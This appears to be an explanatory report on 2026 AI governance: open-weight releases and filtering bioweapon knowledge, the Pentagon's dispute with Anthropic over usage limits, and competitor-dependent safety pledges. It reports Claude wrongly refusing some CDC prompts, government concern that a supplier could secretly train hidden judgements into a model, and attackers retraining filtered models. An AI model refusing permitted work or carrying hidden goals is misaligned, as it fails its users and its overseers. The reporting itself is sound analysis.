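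AISI lists other benefits. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential data to anyone, and can adapt it to its work. The supplier can't change or withdraw the model, so customers can't lose it overnight as Fable 5's users did. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own.

Papadatos thinks Delangue's claim about defence is overstated. He told TechCrunch that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital can't. Both can use the same model, so the advantage goes to whoever can act on its answers faster. That may well be the defender at a company like Hugging Face, which has its own engineers and controls its own code, but probably not at a hospital that relies on an outside supplier for updates. A well-staffed company's success with GLM-5.2 is therefore weak evidence about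 the effect on everyone else.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. A user can remove a filter or a refusal, but would have to get the missing knowledge from another source.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

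The filtered models had much less knowledge of the topics that the researchers used as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 3,000 books. Methods that developers apply after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

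This is the inability argument again, except that the developer creates the inability on purpose. Its advantage over most of the limits in earlier cases is that it doesn't depend on the user's cooperation or the model's good intentions. Few customers want a chatbot that can explain how to start an epidemic, so developers seem to lose little by leaving that knowledge out, and competition gives them less reason to put it back.

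This protection has a large gap, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right papers can add them to the prompt and doesn't need to train the model. The model may explain them less well than one trained on the whole field, but O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering has to work alongside other defences.

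The models were also small. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many, and a larger model may be able to use ordinary biology to work out some of the missing knowledge. Filters also let a few documents through by mistake, and a large model may learn a good deal from them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into one set of parameters, which the developer deletes before release. When the method was used to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, it handled wrongly labelled documents better than filtering did. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much further training as it did with an earlier method of making a finished model forget.

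This approach suits biological weapons much better than hacking. Much of the relevant knowledge about biological weapons is specialised, and a model can be very useful without it. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning, and a developer can't filter those out and still sell a coding model.

Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro anyway. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes an unusually frank part of the launch announcement, in which the company said it had measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. The model then matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

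The two reports may be compatible. Breaking into a network takes many skills besides writing exploits, such as finding passwords and moving from one computer to the next, and Kimi might have done even better without the reduction. But whatever Moonshot removed, Kimi could still complete the attack without AISI modifying it first. A developer that reduces one skill needs to test whether the model can still carry out a whole attack, as well as testing that skill.

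Even if this safeguard worked perfectly, it would protect people only from the models of developers who adopt it. Someone who wants help with a virus will choose a model whose developer left the papers in. But fairly few developers would have to agree, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, and a model built from a filtered one has the same gap in its knowledge at the start. If all of these developers filtered their next models, the most capable open models would gradually stop providing this kind of help. Unfiltered models that people have already downloaded would keep their knowledge.

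## The Pentagon and Anthropic: when a customer wants fewer restrictions

Users of an open-weight model can remove its limits without asking the developer, but a customer who wants fewer limits on a closed model has to negotiate with the developer or buy from another one. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried both to negotiate with Anthropic and to buy from other developers.

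American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon ran Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

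Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack, and launch the strike.

### "All lawful uses"

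In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

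Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By an account the government doesn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work. Or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

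Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February, the same month it was also rewriting its voluntary safety policy. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed Amodei revised contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close."

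### Who decides

The department's case was mostly about authority. Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, and voters can remove the president who commands the armed forces, but they can't remove Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His best evidence was Michael's account of a December meeting. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits, something no commander facing a missile attack would want to depend on.

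Thayer (2026) made a narrower version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He wrote that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier that military missions depend on creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions, and said in its February statement that it had never objected to a particular operation. It kept some limits for two main reasons, reliability and civil liberties. It didn't think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Amodei also told the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered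 records about millions of people but lack the staff to combine them. With AI it could assemble a file on each person, and a promise to obey the law wouldn't prevent that.

The reliability argument should weaken as models improve, and the department can check it when it tests each model before use. The civil liberties argument doesn't depend on Claude's weaknesses, and a more capable model makes it stronger. It is also more political, and the government can fairly reply that Congress should change the law if it is out of date. But until Congress does, a lawful-use clause permits uses that lawmakers didn't foresee and so didn't prohibit.

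The strength of the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto depends on how easily the department could replace it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and a supplier that the customer can replace can veto only the use of its own product. The charge is stronger for an operation already running on Claude, because the department couldn't switch quickly.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February, in a statement carried by WFMD, that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have made little difference to the department. The department wanted the freedom to change its mind later without a supplier's consent.

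### A limit in the contract and a limit in the model

Claude Gov had a weaker version of the safeguards on Anthropic's commercial models. The weaker version recorded risk scores that Anthropic couldn't see, and it couldn't intervene.

The dispute was over the usage policy, the terms that customers accept. Lin called it "a purely contractual limit," because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see what the department did with Claude. The clause worked only as long as the department complied with it. If an analyst had used Claude on Americans' private messages, the clause wouldn't have stopped the software, and Anthropic might never have found out.

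Claude's trained limits entered the case as evidence that it might be unreliable for the military. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an appeals court ruling in a parallel case, notes that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin examined one such episode from 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Biology safeguards are likely to block some requests from an agency that studies dangerous diseases by mistake. Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or even negligent.

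Michael's memorandum justifying the designation also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic answered with evidence that it can't reach, change or shut off a model once the department has installed it, and that a new version replaces the old one only after the department has tested and approved it. The government never rebutted this evidence. It then dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and policy judgements into a future model.

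That is possible in principle, since nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule it out. But the same is true of every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In Lin's reading, it also conceded that signing the new contract would not have removed this risk. The same people would have trained the next Claude with or without the two exclusions.

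So the department punished Anthropic over contract terms, which are easier to see and easier to ignore than limits trained into a model. A customer can read a contract term, argue about it or reject it. A trained limit works without the customer's cooperation, so it protects better against a customer who breaks promises, but it also gives a customer who distrusts the supplier more to fear.

### Two courts, two answers

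The government had made the two designations under different procurement laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On 26 March, Lin suspended one of the designations, along with the presidential order and Hegseth's announcement. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined in its *Order* (2026) to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The two courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

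| | Judge Lin, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and a designation under a law on national security systems | Claude's exclusion under a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
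| Notice and a chance to respond | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly every claim | The department, 2–1 |

The wording of the laws accounts for some of the difference. Lin thought it absurd to treat a supplier as an adversary for insisting openly on contract terms. The 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use, whether or not they are an adversary. Applying it to published restrictions still requires a broad reading. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the statute didn't authorise the exclusion (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

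On free speech, the judges disagreed about whether the department penalised Anthropic for its public criticism or for rejecting the term. The appeals court's majority pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, but the department acted only when the company rejected the term. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and that the penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement. The timing can't show which was the cause, because Anthropic refused the term and criticised the department in the same document.

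The breadth of the penalties is better evidence, and it favours Lin's explanation of the wider orders. Cutting off the Treasury, or forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military, does nothing to make military systems more dependable, and the government conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors. The evidence is less relevant to the narrower exclusion that the appeals court upheld, because a refused contract term is at least a plausible motive for it. That court also gave the government more room to judge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that it is the president and the secretary "who must determine how best to balance the competing risks."

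The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, which often disagree about regulating business, both supported Anthropic by joining the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief for Anthropic in the appeals court, although their employers stood to gain Anthropic's contracts.

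On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). By then Lin had ruled against the government-wide ban, but the appeals court had left the department free to keep Claude out of its own systems.

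### The other vendors

Hegseth was right that he could buy from other companies. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the move off Anthropic was nearly complete and that the department had begun to deploy leading models tuned for military use.

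Hegseth's January order required the contracts for these replacements to permit any lawful use. The remaining limits are the law and whatever each developer builds into its model. OpenAI's deal reportedly came with a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. His judgment is weak evidence, because he was a competitor who had lost the customer that day, and Anthropic published an apology for the memo after it leaked.

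If a safety layer blocks autonomous strikes and the department can't switch it off, it is a stronger limit than Anthropic's clause, which the company had no way to enforce, and it is more likely to interrupt an operation. In that case, the department objected less to limits than to a supplier that stated them as conditions. If the layer blocks only what is already illegal, or the department can have it removed, it adds little to the lawful-use clause.

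Anthropic's refusal therefore mostly changed which company supplied the department. Anthropic did not authorise the two uses of Claude, but its refusal gave the department no reason to avoid them with another model, and the written terms of the replacement contracts were less restrictive. If Parnell described the department's intentions accurately, there may have been no such use to prevent.

The refusal caused some delay, but only because switching was slow. In early March the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. It continued to rely on the company, which it had called an unacceptable threat, for about six months, and it was still moving classified work after the deadline passed at the start of September.

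Refusing may also have become more expensive for the next company. Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. A rival that shares Anthropic's doubts about autonomous weapons now has a reason to keep those doubts out of its contracts, a pressure that Lin's ruling reduces but the appeals court's ruling increases.

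A joint refusal by all the leading developers would have been harder to get around. The department could still have run an open-weight model, with no supplier to object, and accepted being some months behind. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests he might also have tried to force the developers to comply.

The government didn't stop working with Anthropic entirely. In April, while the two were in court, White House officials were discussing Claude Mythos Preview with Amodei, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had started to use it. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI could replace Claude in most work, but no other developer at the time had a model as good at writing exploits.

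## Safety pledges that depend on competitors: Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic loosened one of its own safety pledges on 24 February 2026, the same day Hegseth gave Amodei a deadline to drop the company's contract limits. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had publicly promised in September 2023 "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until it had measures that kept the risk acceptably low.

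Under its old policy, Anthropic set capability thresholds and assigned safeguards to each. Once a model passed a threshold, the company could store or deploy it only with those safeguards in place. This rule led Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The company also pledged to stop development if its safeguards fell too far behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped that pledge.

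Anthropic's pledge was always less binding than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes safety pledges depend on competitors mainly because, if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

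When it announced the change, Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards future models would need. For example, the research organisation RAND says it is "currently not possible" to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model they badly want. Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining future safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but it thought that would defeat the purpose.

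That is a good reason to admit that the safeguards are out of reach, but it does not justify continuing without them, because the old policy existed to stop Anthropic in exactly that situation. The argument for continuing depends on what competitors do. One executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

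Anthropic now separates the safety measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for every leading developer. The first group includes maintaining its protections against known biological weapons. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

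Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and not all the changes weakened it. In April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the group of employees who must see the unredacted reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Anthropic's board can approve further changes after consulting the trust.

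### Appendix A, case by case

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, in Appendix A of the policy, apply only to "highly capable" models, which the company defines by its threshold for automated research. Anthropic reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

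Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally produce a 9-fold improvement in a year, a doubled rate would produce an 81-fold improvement.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
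| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safety measure, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

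Anthropic promises to use any lead it has to work on safety. That promise ends when a rival catches up, even if the risk is not contained. Anthropic also promises to be careful if all its competitors are, but a single lax competitor cancels that promise. The remaining promise, to try to match competitors' better safeguards, should help good ideas spread. If Google invented a better filter, for example, Anthropic could keep releasing models while trying to match it.

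If a rival with weak safeguards is a month behind Anthropic, Appendix A contains no promise to delay, because Anthropic has no real lead, its competitors aren't all careful, and the rival has no safeguards worth copying. Yet a close race against a careless rival is probably where a delay would be hardest to make and a promise to delay would be most useful.

Since April the policy has said that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. Anthropic described this as a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. But competitors and the public can rely on a freedom to pause much less than on a promise to do so.

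The standard of evidence also favours continuing over delaying. Anthropic's promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about other companies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If it doesn't know how careful a secretive rival is, the promises don't require it to delay.

Anthropic takes on extra duties if it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and justifies continuing its own work partly by arguing that rivals would impose much of that risk anyway. It must publish an analysis of those rivals, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to get governments to act. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. These duties make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly, but they don't limit how much risk it can justify.

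### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

In November 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated research. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) explains that the company based this on the progress it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because a company's overall progress can double before any one model can replace its researchers.

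METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as normal. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed it.

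Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and didn't say whether Appendix A now applied. It would struggle to show that it had a clear lead, because OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. It would also struggle to show that every competitor was careful. So Anthropic may already be in the situation where it hasn't promised to delay.

Amodei disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models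 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up about half of it. The delay is good evidence that a company can hold back without a binding promise. But competitors couldn't have counted on it in advance, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

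### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI had written competitors into its own policy ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 considers what happens if another developer releases a model rated High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
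2. It judges that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI makes a promise but reserves the right to withdraw it, while Anthropic makes its most demanding promises only if its competitors' behaviour meets certain conditions. The public can rely more on OpenAI's approach because the safeguards stay in place until the company announces a change.

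The weak point is the judgement about overall risk. Once a rival's dangerous model is available without safeguards, OpenAI could argue that relaxing its own safeguards adds almost no risk, and every other developer could argue the same. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits this weakening but doesn't prevent it. If a rival's safeguards were rated 2 out of 10, OpenAI could lower its own from 8 to 3 and still meet the requirement.

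OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. Using it properly would require a public acknowledgement, and there is no sign of one, though an unannounced relaxation would be harder for outsiders to detect. OpenAI may have had an opportunity to use the clause, since open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 have answered dual-use biology questions without refusing, but it would first have to confirm that such a model reached its High level. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it followed its own standard while competitors kept selling their models.

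### What is one developer's restraint worth?

Some invented numbers show what Anthropic's argument needs. Suppose three developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.02)³ = 5.9%.

If one developer cuts its own risk to 0.1%, the total falls to 4.1%. If the other two respond by becoming more reckless, and their risk rises to 3% each, the total is 6.0%, slightly higher than before the first developer made its cut.

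| Careful developer | Each of the other two | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4.1% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.1% |
| Stops completely | 2% | 4.0% |

In this example, one developer's restraint raises the overall risk only if the other two raise their risks above about 2.9%, an increase of almost half. That could happen if the careful developer's customers, investors and researchers moved to companies that used the gains to go faster. The rivals' risks could instead fall if they copied its safeguards, as in the row where they fall to 1%. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to estimate its size.

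The last row bears on Anthropic's claim that a careful developer should stay in the race. Stopping completely produces nearly the same total as continuing at 0.1%, so the case for staying depends almost entirely on the careful developer making the others safer. It might do this by publishing research, lobbying for better laws or setting an example, but if its presence mainly makes the others hurry, it should stop.

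### The most optimistic of five

One company's caution can fail even if its rivals aren't reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want to do good and can each take some action alone. If each acts on their own judgement, the member most optimistic about the action determines whether it happens.

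Suppose publishing a certain model would be harmful, and five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would be good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that someone publishes is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

If one developer becomes a perfect judge, the chance falls only to 34%, because the other four can still misjudge. Real developers read the same research and may make the same mistakes, which would bring the chance closer to 10%.

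As a remedy, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that members give weight to what the group thinks, for example by discussing the decision or voting on it. A developer about to release something its equally capable rivals have all withheld should ask whether they noticed a danger it missed. A competitor's release is also poor evidence that releasing is safe. The first to release tends to be the most optimistic, so a pledge that loosens when one competitor goes ahead gives too much weight to that competitor's judgement.

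### Racing to the precipice

Competition can also make sensible developers take risks that they would all prefer to avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

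A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows how capable each team is, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ. It prefers to let the leader win as long as

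*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full precautions if its lead, Δ, is at least *e*. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.5, it takes full precautions and there is no risk of disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. For *n* teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and μ, that level is μ/(*ne*), again capped at 1. At μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams take full precautions and four take half. The danger is smaller when μ is large, because skill then matters more than willingness to take risks.

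Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and greater enmity can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can knowledge of capabilities. In their example with two teams, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. When both teams know both capabilities, the chance averages about 42% over all possible leads, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. The result concerns knowledge of the teams' capabilities, not their precautions, so it doesn't show that secrecy about safety is good.

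The model has a single race with a single winner. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can respond to each other's behaviour, so they have more opportunity to cooperate than the teams in the model. The model also leaves out customers who avoid unsafe products, and courts and regulators that punish the developers of those products.

Even so, the model's leader behaves much as Anthropic promises to in Appendix A, taking full precautions when far ahead and fewer when a rival is close. It does this out of self-interest, without any pledge. Anthropic has promised least for when competitors are close, which is when a pledge would add the most. A pledge could still help a company with a long lead if investors were pressing it to hurry.

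### Does restraint spread?

Anthropic has reason to think its example influenced others. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act then began requiring leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic caused. Around the international AI summits of 2023 and 2024, governments were also asking developers for safety policies, so some of the companies might have written them anyway. The laws make it harder for a company to have no framework, but a company that writes its own can still choose modest commitments.

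In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way that restraint spreads. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and he has a strong incentive to believe in the strategy. A practice that attracts recruits also may not prevent a catastrophe.

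Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but doubts the wider strategy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages other companies to race too. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that leading on safety justifies the extra racing. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can set an example without leading, though he thinks this works less well.

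Evidence also suggests that restraint erodes. Of the three companies with the best-known early policies, OpenAI had made its safeguards adjustable by April 2025, and Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause by February 2026. Both cited what other developers might do, although neither said that a particular competitor had already forced the change. If each developer writes its policy expecting the others to be careless, standards can fall before any of them has been careless.

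GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, worries in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it still prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It thinks the roadmap and risk reports make Anthropic more transparent, though they rely largely on the company's own account. It thinks that whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

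Mowshowitz also has a mixed view of Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credits the company with taking bold stands that required substantial sacrifice, but finds some of its actions deeply disappointing. He thinks a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires.

### Attempts to bind everyone

A rule that applied to every leading developer would remove much of the reason for these escape clauses. In 2026 people inside the companies began asking for one. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on treaties limiting intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading developers would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed down. The mathematician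 Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead."

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools matter because a company that slows down needs some way to check that its rivals have done the same.

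In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry control the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his call for a slowdown, according to Axios.

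His November essay outlined a law that would require leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human guidance. After training a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

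Anthropic is now trying a shorter version of the wait, in which it will leave 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. The difference fits the rest of Anthropic's policy, which accepts a small burden alone and a larger one if its rivals must bear it too. Fourteen days is long enough to run some tests, but probably not to fix any serious problem they reveal.

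Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that Amodei's position doesn't go far enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

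The size of the lead supports Lifland's concern. The best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, are about four to seven months behind in hacking. Two 90-day waits would total six months, so a purely American speed limit could use up most of that lead within two generations of models. The loss might be smaller if Chinese developers progress partly by learning from American models, because slowing the leaders would then slow the followers too. Even then, the speed limit wouldn't provide the years that Lifland thinks are necessary.

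David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the opposite complaint. Axios reported in December that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion has some basis. Rich companies can more easily afford audits and embedded evaluators, and Anthropic already does much of what Amodei wants the law to require. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic earlier in the autumn would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than no bill.

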